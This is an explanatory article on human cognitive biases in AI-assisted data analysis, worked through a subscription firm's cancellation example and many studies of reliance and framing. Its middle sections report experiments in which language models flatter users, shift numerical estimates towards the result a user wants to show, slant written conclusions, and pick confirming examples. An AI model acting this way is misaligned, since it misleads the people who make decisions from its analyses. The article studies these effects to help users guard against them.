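# Cognitive Biases When People Rely on AI for Data Analysis

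## Where human judgment enters an AI-assisted analysis

An AI analysis tool is any AI system that answers questions from data. People ask such tools why sales fell, which patients need a second look or whether a policy worked, and then act on the answers. The software does the arithmetic, but people still word the question, supply or omit background facts, and decide what to do with the result. A cognitive bias, which is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard such as the rules of probability, can enter at each of these points. Psychologists described most of the biases discussed here long before people could query data in plain English. Software now comes between the biased judgment and the final number, and it can make the bias worse or reduce it.

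### The tools and their use

The oldest kind of AI analysis tool gives predictions as advice. It does one job, such as scoring loan applicants or labelling scans, and a person accepts or overrules each output. Much of the experimental evidence on how people use AI advice comes from these tools, because a single label is easy to mark right or wrong.

A chatbot that runs code is more flexible. The user uploads a table and asks a question in ordinary words. The chatbot writes a short program, runs it and describes the result. The user can then ask for something else.

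A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and uses the results to decide its next step without being asked. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes the usual routine in economics. A researcher puts the datasets in a folder, states the question and perhaps outlines a design. The agent then inspects the data, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and settles on an estimate to report. The researcher's instruction may name an exact statistical method or ask for little more than something interesting.

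The distinction between chatbots and agents is not sharp. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that during one week of June 2026, 60% of exchanges with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 22% of exchanges with ChatGPT used at least one external tool, such as a web search or a code interpreter.

Estimates of how many people use AI to analyse data depend on who is counted. Statistics Canada reports that 19.2% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the second quarter of 2026, up from 12.2% a year earlier. Among those users, 36.6% applied it to data analytics, and the share with AI-based decision-making systems rose from 5.7% to 13.7%. In the United States, Gallup reports that 52% of workers use AI in their jobs, though only 16% of those users mention help with coding.

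The most direct count of coding agent use in research comes from Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), which surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. About 81% had tried generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists and 6% in public health. These figures could be too high or too low. Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, and recruited respondents for a study that offered access to its models, which probably attracted people curious about them. But the question covered only command-line agents, so it missed anyone who used only a desktop app. The survey is also nine months old, and the market is changing fast. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an estimate that yearly spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4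 billion in 2025.

OpenAI's own records show the same unevenness. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of users on business accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of users on personal accounts. The total number of weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026.

People still make many of the decisions when they hand work to an AI agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which an automated classifier attributed each meaningful decision to the person or to the model. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Planning and execution are harder to separate in data analysis than in software. For example, code that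 drops incomplete records looks like execution but can change the answer.

### One analysis from question to decision

A hypothetical subscription firm has 10,000 customers, of whom 200 (2%) cancel each month. Its customer retention manager suspects that a recent price rise is driving people away, and asks an AI analysis tool about cancellations.

The manager starts by wording the question, and that wording can bias the result. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused only by how the same facts are worded. For example, "2% of customers cancel each month" and "98% of customers stay each month" report the same fact, but the first sounds like a problem. The manager could ask what distinguishes the customers who left, or could ask for evidence that the price rise drove them out. The second request shows confirmation bias, which means seeking, reading or reporting evidence in ways that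 favour what one already believes. It also invites sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. Confirmation bias and sycophancy reinforce each other, since a leading question gives the model a belief to agree with.

The next step is choosing the data and method. The most important background fact here is the base rate, which is how common something is in the whole population before considering any evidence about a particular case. Base-rate neglect means giving that figure too little weight when judging the case. Suppose the tool finds a pattern of late logins that is twice as common among customers who leave as among those who stay. A customer who fits the pattern still has only about a 4% chance of cancelling this month, even though the pattern sounds alarming, because so few customers cancel at all.

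A related mistake is sample-size neglect, which means trusting a pattern in a small sample as much as the same pattern in a large one. For example, a firm with an average cancellation rate of 2% might find that 2 of its 20 customers in a small town cancelled. The town's rate is 10%, five times the average, but one fewer cancellation would have halved it.

The manager and the tool must also make several smaller choices, often without anyone noticing that they are choices. Does a cancellation count on the day of the request or at the end of the paid period? Should the analysis cover one month, three or six? Should it include trial customers? Should the comparison be with last year, or with customers whose price did not change? These four questions allow 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses, each of which a reasonable analyst could defend. Different defensible choices can lead to different results from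 the same data, which statisticians call the problem of forking paths. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that prior beliefs can influence which paths analysts explore, how they read the intermediate results and which result they report. Human analysts have always faced this problem, but an agent can run all 24 versions in minutes, where the same search once took weeks.

Computation leaves the least room for human bias, but errors still occur. Code can crash, or it can fail silently by running and returning a wrong number. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) report in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* that agents remove only about half of the silent failures. Human bias returns when people check the code. A manager who expected the price rise to be the cause has little reason to look for a mistake in code that confirms it.

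Then the tool writes a report, and its written conclusions can differ from what its numbers support. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an agent whose written verdicts changed when it was told to seek support for a hypothesis, while its estimates barely moved. The reader's judgment also matters, and it can be affected by anchoring, which means staying too close to the first number or answer one has seen. If the opening line of the report blames the price rise for 120 of the 200 cancellations, the manager may later doubt that figure but lower it only to 100 when the evidence supports 30.

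The analysis ends with a decision, such as whether to reverse the price rise or offer discounts to the customers the tool has flagged. The danger here is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. It can lead to overreliance, which is following the tool when it is wrong. Underreliance, which is rejecting the tool when it is right, also costs the firm money. Some designers try to counter automation bias with cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before they can see or accept the tool's answer.

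### Four outcomes of advice

Overreliance and underreliance are behaviours, so in principle researchers can count them. Trust is different, because people may rely on a system they do not much trust simply to save time, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*. One of the two most common ways of counting comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A person answers alone, sees the tool's advice, then gives a final answer. If the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, the person can keep a right answer despite wrong advice, drop a right answer after wrong advice, adopt right advice, or refuse right advice.

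Suppose the firm tests its manager on the records of 100 past customers, half of whom cancelled in the following month. (A random hundred would contain only about two who did, and anyone who answered "stays" every time would score 98.) For each customer the manager predicts "cancels" or "stays", sees the tool's prediction and may then revise. The two agree from the start on 60 customers and disagree on 40, and the 40 divide like this:

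| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Keeps the right answer | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Drops it (overreliance) | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Adopts the right advice | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Refuses it (underreliance) | 10 |

Relative AI reliance is how often a person adopts correct advice after giving a wrong first answer. Here it is 15 / (15 + 10), or 60%. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps a correct first answer after receiving wrong advice. Here it is 12 / (12 + 3), or 80%. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both.

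Both ratios are necessary because a manager who always followed the tool would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, while one who always ignored it would score the reverse. In the first trial that used these measures, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The group that saw advice without explanations scored about 30% on relative AI reliance and 72% on relative self-reliance, so its main error was rejecting good advice.

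The ratios are also related to accuracy. Suppose that on the 60 customers where manager and tool agreed, both were right about 50 and wrong about 10, and the manager left those answers alone. The manager was then right about 65 customers before seeing any advice, the tool about 75, and the manager with the tool about 77 (50 + 12 + 15). Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases like this, where person and tool together do better than either would alone. This standard is demanding, because if the manager had dropped four more correct answers, the manager with the tool would have done worse than the tool alone.

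Both ratios exclude the 60 customers on whom the manager and the tool agreed from the start. If the manager thought "stays", the tool's output was "stays" and the final answer was "stays", nobody can tell whether the manager relied on the tool or would have given the same answer without it. Counting such cases makes reliance look much stronger than it is. The manager's final answers match the tool's on 78 of the 100 customers, but the manager switched to the tool's answer on only 18 of them.

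Researchers measure reliance in different ways. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found ten that used the two ratios or the thinking behind them, and another ten that used an older scheme based only on the advice and the final answer. A person who starts with a wrong answer and keeps it after receiving matching wrong advice has overrelied under the older scheme, but Schemmer and colleagues' scheme treats the case as no evidence about reliance. Two studies can therefore report different rates of overreliance from identical behaviour.

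The newer scheme seems better for measuring whether advice changed anybody's mind, but it misses the harm that agreement can do, as when a tool confirms a manager's wrong hunch and the manager stops checking. If a tool were completely sycophantic and always echoed the user's first answer, there would never be a disagreement, and both ratios would be zero divided by zero. The scheme also needs answers that are plainly right or wrong, whereas a chatbot's report on cancellations may be right about the trend and wrong about the cause. Finally, asking people to answer before they see the advice is itself a mild form of cognitive forcing. Most of the studies in the review asked for a first answer, so they may understate how readily people follow a tool in ordinary work, where nobody requires one.

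### With the tool and without it

A tool amplifies a bias if people show more of it with the tool than without it, and reduces the bias if they show less, so both conditions have to be measured. Suppose 40 of 100 managers using the tool treat every flagged customer as likely to cancel, ignoring the 2% base rate. This is base-rate neglect, and it may be expensive, but that figure alone doesn't show that the tool made the bias worse. The tool reduced the bias if 60 of the same managers made the mistake on a matching task without it, and amplified the bias if only 20 did.

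The managers tested with the AI tool and those tested without it need to be the same people, or at least groups that do not differ in any way that matters, because people vary a great deal in how well they handle probabilities. Comparing a firm's keenest AI users with colleagues who avoid the tool would mix the tool's effect with pre-existing differences. Comparing the managers' answers with the correct ones is not enough either, since it shows how large the error is but not how large it would have been without the tool.

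Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, also call for a baseline of human decisions that the tool has not influenced, and acknowledge that biases in people and in AI may either reinforce or correct each other. In their experiment, people diagnosed a series of fictitious patients, each before and after seeing a tool's advice. The answers given before the advice may not be a clean baseline, because someone who has already seen the tool's advice on a dozen patients may have absorbed its tendencies and may apply them to the thirteenth before seeing any new advice.

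## Wording the question without suggesting the answer

The wording of the retention manager's question makes some answers more likely than others before the tool starts its analysis. Suppose the firm also sent a redesigned email to 4,000 of its 10,000 customers in the month of the price rise. The manager has read a few angry replies to it and asks the tool, "Why is the new email driving cancellations?"

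### What a question settles before the tool reads any data

A question about data usually specifies an outcome (what to count), a comparison (which groups of customers to compare) and a direction (which way the answer should point). The manager's question specifies the outcome and the direction but not the comparison. The tool could answer it by listing the complaints in the exit comments of the 100 customers who got the email and then cancelled. Even if that list were accurate, the manager wouldn't know whether customers who never got the email cancelled just as often.

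A better version would be "Did customers who received the new email cancel at a different rate from those who did not, and what else could explain a difference?" To answer this, the tool has to calculate two rates. Of the 4,000 customers who received the email, 100 cancelled (2.5%), compared with 100 of the 6,000 who did not receive it (about 1.7%). So far, the email appears to have increased cancellations.

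The second half of the question is there to catch cases like this one. Suppose people who joined in the past six months cancel more often than others, whatever the firm sends them, and the marketing team sent the email to most recent joiners.

| Customers | Got the email | Of whom cancelled | Did not get it | Of whom cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in the past six months | 1,600 | 64 (4%) | 400 | 16 (4%) |
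| Joined earlier | 2,400 | 36 (1.5%) | 5,600 | 84 (1.5%) |
| All | 4,000 | 100 (2.5%) | 6,000 | 100 (1.7%) |

The email made no difference among either recent joiners or older customers. The gap in the bottom row arises only because recent joiners were 40% of the customers who got the email and about 7% of those who did not, which statisticians call confounding. A good tool might check for confounding after either question, but only the second question includes that request.

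The rewritten question still singles out the email, although the price went up in the same month. The manager could leave the email out of the question and ask how the customers who cancelled differ from those who stayed. But then the tool has so many things to compare that some will differ by chance. If the manager is deciding whether to keep sending the email, the narrower question seems better.

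### The same numbers as gains and as losses

Wording can also sway the person who asks, before any software is involved. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, contains the best-known demonstration. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option.

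A second group read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble, whereas most of the first group had chosen the certain option. Yet saving 200 of 600 people is the same as letting 400 die, and all four descriptions give an average of 200 survivors.

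A manager who reads that 98% of customers stay or that 2% leave isn't choosing whether to gamble, so we can't infer from the disease problem how strongly the manager would react to either form. But the form does affect how big a change looks. If monthly cancellations go from 200 to 240, the share who leave rises by a fifth, from 2% to 2.4%, while the share who stay falls from 98% to 97.6%. A manager who asks the tool why cancellations "jumped 20%" has started from the alarming version. Asking for the counts and both percentages is an easy precaution.

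### How people phrase their questions

People sometimes put their beliefs into their search terms. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine and crime rates, and then wrote a search term for each. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way the terms leaned. Between 9% and 34% leaned one way, depending on the topic, so most were neutral. The terms tended to lean toward the writer's prior belief on every topic, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

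The correlation was higher, 0.34, when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had wanted to confirm what they already believed, and the result barely changed when the researchers left those people out. The manager, too, may sincerely want to know what is wrong with the email and still write a leading question.

Leung and Urminsky assigned the leaning terms at random to find out whether they did any harm. Some people searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad", with similar pairs for five other topics. Afterwards, the groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their assigned terms, by amounts ranging from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. The search results seem to have caused this, rather than the words themselves, because the assigned term had no detectable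 effect when the researchers secretly showed everyone the same balanced results on caffeine.

Chatbots produced a similar effect. Another 774 people read an answer from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to one of two opposing queries. The two groups' beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers mentioned the opposing view. The search term also affected behavior in a laboratory study with Google, where 52% of students told to look up the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those told to look up its risks.

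*Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* describes an experiment with a contrasting result. People searched online about a piece of misinformation, and some were told to look for support for what they already thought. Searching reduced false belief whatever the instructions, and the largest drop was among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and had been told to look for support. The two findings may differ because a leading query does little damage when most of the available pages contradict it. But for caffeine, a search engine can find respectable pages on either side.

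None of these experiments recorded what people type when they give an AI tool a table of their own data, so they don't show how many data-analysis prompts are leading, or how strongly. The rate could be lower than for search terms, since analysts often have some training in asking neutral questions. It could be higher because a prompt can run to several paragraphs, which leaves much more room for the writer's theory than a three- or four-word search term.

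### How the tool responds to a leading prompt

Language models tend to agree with their users. Stanford researchers gave 11 models questions about personal conflicts, including 2,000 based on Reddit posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong (Stanford University, 2026). Every model took the user's side more often than people did. Separate tests are needed to find out whether models also do this on questions with a right answer.

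The simplest test adds one sentence to a prompt and checks whether accuracy falls. Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, used 144 yes/no questions about company earnings reports, which required reading tables and doing sums. The added sentence was mild, saying that the user thought the answer was B but was curious to hear the model's view. The accuracy of Mistral, a small open model, fell from about 75% to 52%. When the sentence named A instead, accuracy fell by about two points, too little to tell from chance. On a separate set of questions about sport, suggesting B lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by about seven points and GPT-4's by less than one. All of these models are obsolete, and one might have expected from the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the problem would fade with better models.

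More recent models still react to how firmly the user states a view. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable matters, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into ten statements, some of them plain assertions and others beginning with "I believe" or "I am convinced". Two AI graders then scored the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Answers to questions scored close to zero, and answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the statements, scores rose with the user's expressed confidence. GPT-4o was clearly more sycophantic than the two newer models.

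Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, since a bare question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. If the manager asks "Why is the new email driving cancellations?", the manager is asserting that the email is driving cancellations and asking only for the reason. That question probably belongs with the statements, though Dubois and colleagues did not test questions of this kind.

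A biased remark earlier in the conversation has a less predictable effect. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested eight models from 2024 on decision problems, each in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger a bias. Before the decision, the model saw either nothing, a neutral message from a user, or a message showing one of nine human biases. The researchers measured how far the model's decision differed between the two versions, on a scale where 1 is the strongest bias.

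The neutral message alone made seven of the eight models more biased. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.35 to 0.44. Replacing the neutral message with a biased one lowered the score to 0.40, perhaps because an openly biased remark makes the model more cautious. Most of the other models followed the same pattern. A message showing confirmation bias was no more likely to produce confirmation bias than any other kind, so models don't simply adopt the user's bias, at least from passing remarks. The manager's leading question differs from these remarks because it is the task itself.

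### Estimates that move with the request

An experiment on hospital prices comes closest to the manager's situation. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, invented five years of price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. They built in a price rise in three of six departments, averaging about 4.2% across all six by the end of the period. Because the rise was gradual, a sound analysis that averaged over the whole period would find about 2%. They gave the data to 14 models that could run code on it. In one prompt, they asked the models to determine the effect of mergers on prices. In another, they said the user wanted to show that prices had risen, and in a third, that the user wanted to show they had not. They ran each prompt 15 or 30 times per model, and repeated the whole experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops.

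The estimates differed even though the data were identical each time. Among the most accurate models, a request to show a rise generally increased the estimate, and a request to show no rise moved it towards zero. The shift towards zero was especially strong for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the best performers on the neutral prompt. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can identify many ways to analyse the data, and infer what result the user hopes for, has more ways to produce that result.

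One could object that the models did as they were told, since a user who asks for help showing something may want a case for one side, as a client does from a lawyer. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could change its emphasis or add caveats while keeping its estimate fixed. I think that is a fair standard for a number used in a decision, but the experiment still measures obedience to a slanted request as much as sensitivity to wording. The trade-off between accuracy and steadiness is less certain than the shifts, because it is based on a comparison of 14 models, all about a year old.

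The results also differ from those in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, where the agent's written verdict changed but its estimates barely did. A reader who sees only the verdict would be misled in either case, but checking the estimates would prevent this only in that paper's case.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, studied the written report separately from the analysis. They gave one unnamed model a finished summary of statistical results and asked it to explain what the results showed. They used four sets of results and four prompts, with 30 reports for each pairing. One prompt was neutral, one asked for complete honesty, a harsh one asked the model to look only for weaknesses, and a favourable one asked for the strongest positive case. An AI judge that knew the correct reading marked whether each report's conclusion was wrong and whether its tone was slanted.

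| Results the model had to explain | Harsh prompt: wrong conclusion | Harsh prompt: slanted tone | Favourable prompt: wrong conclusion | Favourable prompt: slanted tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 97% | 100% | 3% | 47% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 83% | 0% | 13% |
| No effect, in a large sample | 7% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| No clear effect, in a small sample | 70% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

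With the neutral prompt, at most 3% of the reports on any set of results had a wrong conclusion and at most 7% had a slanted tone. The wording of the prompt changed the tone of reports more easily than their conclusions. The clearest case was the large sample with no effect, where the favourable prompt slanted the tone of 90% of the reports but made none of their conclusions wrong.

Some factual errors went against what the user wanted. When the favourable prompt was used with the small sample, most of the reports did not claim a positive finding, but they wrongly described the result as clear evidence of no effect. The sample had only 24 cases, six for each type of task, which is too few to tell a true absence of effect from an effect that the study missed. The prompt caused this error, but it is not sycophancy in the ordinary sense of the word.

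The tone figures need to be read with care. Balani and Panda defined a report as slanted in tone only if its conclusion was correct, but their judge also gave that mark to nearly all the reports that wrongly dismissed the real effect, so it was evidently marking tone in general. The study used one unnamed model and one summary for each kind of result, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tools. Still, the 97% figure is a warning against assuming that asking for brutal criticism is safe, since the harsh prompt led the model to explain away a solid finding by questioning the sample size and the scoring.

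### Why matching examples raise confidence

A tool can mislead a careful reasoner without stating anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The probability of a hypothesis h after seeing evidence d is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the chance of seeing d if h were true:

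p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Repeated use of the rule leads towards the truth if the evidence comes from the real world. Batista and Griffiths model a sycophantic chatbot as one that supplies the examples one would expect if the user's current hypothesis, h*, were true. The user treats these examples as a fair sample and applies the rule as usual.

Suppose the manager thinks the email is equally likely to be driving cancellations or to be harmless. If it is driving them, 60% of departing customers would mention it in their exit comments, compared with 20% if it is harmless. A comment that mentions the email therefore triples the odds that the email is to blame (60 / 20), and a comment that does not mention it halves them (40 / 80).

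The email is actually harmless. If the tool picks ten comments at random, about two will mention it. The odds that the email is to blame become 3² × (1/2)⁸ = 9/256, and the manager's belief that it is falls from 50% to about 3%. If the tool picks comments to fit the manager's suspicion, about six will mention the email. The odds become 3⁶ × (1/2)⁴ = 729/16, or about 46 to 1, and the manager's belief rises to 98%. In both cases, all the comments are genuine and the manager's arithmetic is correct.

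Batista and Griffiths also prove that such examples bring people no closer to the truth on average. In a large group of managers in this position, half might tell the tool that they suspect the email and half that they think it is harmless. Each then receives one comment chosen to fit that view. Across the whole group, 40% see a comment that mentions the email and raise their belief to 75%, while 60% see one that does not and lower theirs to 33.3%. The average is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33.3% = 50%, which is where it started. As more comments arrive, the two halves become certain of opposite conclusions, and the average stays at 50%.

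The argument requires the user to assume wrongly that the sample is fair, but it doesn't require the user to have confirmation bias. A manager who knew how the tool had picked the comments could discount them. The argument also applies better to examples than to totals. A cancellation rate computed from all 10,000 customers doesn't depend on which customers the tool picks, although the tool can still choose which rates to mention.

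To test the idea on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They showed 557 participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, each participant told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their current guess and how sure they were of it, and the chatbot replied with another set of numbers that followed the rule.

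The researchers varied how the chatbot picked the numbers. When it was told to pick numbers that fit the participant's guess (such as 8, 10, 12), 8.4% of participants found the rule. When it was told to pick numbers that broke the guess (such as 2, 8, 14), 14.1% did. With no instructions on how to choose, only 5.9% found the rule, and their confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. Participants did best when they saw random sets of even numbers, chosen regardless of their guess. Of these participants, 29.5% found the rule, five times the share with the uninstructed chatbot.

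Random numbers also lowered people's confidence by 57 points on average. That was appropriate for the 70% who still had the wrong rule, but it may have been unpleasant. The random group had the most missing final ratings, 16% compared with 2% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Dropouts probably do not explain the result. If 16% of the random group had also given no final guess and we counted them all as failures, the success rate would still be about 25%.

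The comparison between confirming and challenging examples is weaker, since the gap between 8.4% and 14.1% could be chance. The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well. When the true rule is broader than the guess, every example that fits the guess also fits the rule, so confirming examples cannot expose the mistake. The email case has the same structure. A recent joiner who got the email and cancelled fits the manager's theory, but also the theory that recent joiners leave anyway. The 400 recent joiners who never got the email would help distinguish the two theories, but a tool that looks for examples of the email's harm is unlikely to show them.

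### What the user can do

Using neutral wording is the best-supported step. In Balani and Panda's experiment, the neutral prompt produced almost no wrong conclusions. The prompt that demanded complete honesty did no better, and on the small sample it was slightly worse, with 4 wrong reports out of 30 compared with 1 for the neutral prompt.

Dubois and colleagues also compared ways to fix a prompt that states an opinion. On the scale of their statistical model, where lower means less sycophantic, unchanged prompts scored 1.13. Adding an instruction not to be sycophantic lowered the score to 0.51, having the model first rephrase the statement as a question lowered it to 0.16, and having a separate model do the rephrasing lowered it to −0.55. So a manager who has already written a leading prompt might do better to have the tool turn it into an open question than to ask it to be objective. The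 UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary of the work gives users similar advice, but it lists prompts with a factually correct answer as still to be tested, and most questions about cancellations have such an answer.

The evidence for asking for the opposite case is more mixed. Leung and Urminsky had people search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and asked some of them beforehand to consider how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. This reduced the gap between the benefits and risks groups by about half, from 1.67 points on a seven-point scale to 0.87. Searching a second time did not help, though that study had only 130 participants.

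The wording of a request for the opposite case also matters. Telling the AI to tear the finding apart risks the error that Balani and Panda found with the harsh prompt. It seems safer to ask what the data would look like if the email had no effect, and then whether they look like that. Allen and Peterson recommend running the same analysis with a neutral request, a request to support the hypothesis and a request to refute it. The manager could make each request in a separate conversation so that one answer doesn't influence the next. If the estimated effect of the email changes between conversations, the wording is partly responsible.

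Rewording is also risky because the manager might keep going until the answer suits. In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) compare this to the way some researchers adjust an analysis until the result is statistically significant. They recommend writing down the prompts in advance and reporting later changes. Their paper is an opinion piece without an experiment, and its broader advice to avoid language models for most data analysis fits poorly with tools that write code anyone can rerun. But the recommendation about prompts takes little effort to follow. The manager can save the first neutral question before seeing any result, and treat answers to later versions as less trustworthy.

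Withholding one's own view is the easiest step, and there is good reason to expect it to help. In Sun and Kok's experiment, a single suggested answer could make an older model much less accurate, and in the number puzzle, people did best when the examples were unrelated to their guess. Disguising the view is much less effective than leaving it out. When Dubois and colleagues had models rewrite "I believe" as "the user believes", sycophancy fell only a little, and by less than when they simply told the models not to be sycophantic.

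A manager can take this too far by leaving out facts along with opinions. In this case, the marketing team sent the email mainly to recent joiners. The tool may not be able to find that in the table, and without it the comparison between 2.5% and 1.7% is easy to misread. The manager should include that fact and leave out the suspicion that the email is to blame.

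## Giving the tool the base rate

The manager's prompt should include the base rate, 2% of customers a month, along with the neutral question. That figure determines how seriously to take a warning about any one customer, and the tool can't always find it in the data.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose the manager drops the question about the email and has the tool build a model that flags customers who are likely to cancel next month. The model flags 80% of the customers who will leave and 10% of those who will stay. It is tempting to conclude that a flagged customer has about an 80% chance of leaving. But 80% is the chance that a leaver gets a flag, and the manager needs the chance that a flagged customer is a leaver. Bayes' rule, written out in full, turns one into the other:

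P(leaves | flag) = P(flag | leaves) × P(leaves) / [P(flag | leaves) × P(leaves) + P(flag | stays) × P(stays)]

The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is the share of all customers who leave and have a flag. The bottom is the share who have a flag, whether they leave or not. With the firm's numbers, the fraction is (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.114, or about 14%.

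The same calculation is easier to follow in counts.

| Customers | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will leave | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Will stay | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| All | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 flagged customers, 160 will leave. The other 980 are false alarms, and they outnumber the leavers six to one because far more customers stay than leave. The flag is still informative, since 14% of flagged customers will leave, which is seven times the average rate. With the same model, 47% of flagged customers would leave at a firm that lost 10% of its customers a month, and only about 4% would at a firm that lost 0.5%.

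Believing that 80% of flagged customers are leaving, when only 14% are, could be expensive. Suppose the firm offers every flagged customer a $5 discount, which persuades one leaver in four to stay, and each customer kept is worth $60. The discounts cost $5,700. A manager who thinks 912 of the 1,140 are leaving expects to keep 228 of them, worth $13,680. Only 160 are leaving, so the firm keeps 40, worth $2,400, and loses $3,300.

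### What the question hides

When a manager asks "Which customers are about to leave?", the tool can answer with a list of 1,140 names. The list may be the best one possible from the data, but the manager can't tell from it that most of those customers will stay.

Asking how good the model is may not help. The tool could correctly reply that the model catches 80% of leavers and classifies 90% of customers correctly (160 + 8,820 out of 10,000). Both figures sound reassuring, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly. The manager also needs the share of flagged customers who actually leave, which data scientists call precision. The manager could ask, "In a recent month that you didn't use to build the model, how many customers would it have flagged, how many of those cancelled, and how many customers cancelled in total?" The answers would be 1,140, 160 and 200. The manager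 could then compare the cancellation rate among flagged customers, 14%, with the rate among all customers, 2%.

Sometimes the base rate can't be worked out from the data the tool is given. To keep the file small, the manager might upload the records of all 200 customers who left last month and only 200 who stayed. The model would flag 160 of the first group and 20 of the second, so 89% of the flagged customers in the file would be leavers. That figure is correct for the file but far too high for the firm's customers as a whole. Language models may make base-rate errors of their own, but here the answer would be misleading even if the arithmetic were perfect. The manager has to tell the tool that about 2% of customers cancel each month, and that the file contains every leaver but only a small sample of those who stayed.

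The opposite mistake is to count the base rate twice. If the tool gives each customer a probability of leaving that already accounts for the 2%, the manager shouldn't lower it again. The manager can check this by averaging the probabilities across all 10,000 customers, which should give about 2%. If the average is 30%, the tool was probably trained on a file with too many leavers in it.

### Why people overlook it

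People who know the base rate often make little use of it. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) reports the best-known demonstration, in which Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer.

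The average answer was 50% in the group with few engineers and 55% in the group with many. Bayes' rule requires a much bigger gap. However strong a description is as evidence, the odds that it belongs to an engineer should be 5.4 times as high in the second group (7/3 divided by 3/7). If the first group gives a description 50%, the second should give it about 84%.

One description was deliberately uninformative. It said that a man called Dick was 30, married, able, motivated and popular with colleagues. The median answer was 50% in both groups, when it should have been 30% in one and 70% in the other. People who were given no description gave the correct figures, so they knew how to use the base rate but stopped using it once they had something to read about the person. A retention manager could easily do the same after reading a flagged customer's profile, even if nothing in it distinguished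 leavers from other customers.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge probability by resemblance. They described a tidy, unsociable student, Tom W., to 114 psychology graduate students, and more than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education. Another group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science. The psychology students also had little trust in the description. It came from a kind of personality test that they thought would pick the right field out of nine only 23% of the time.

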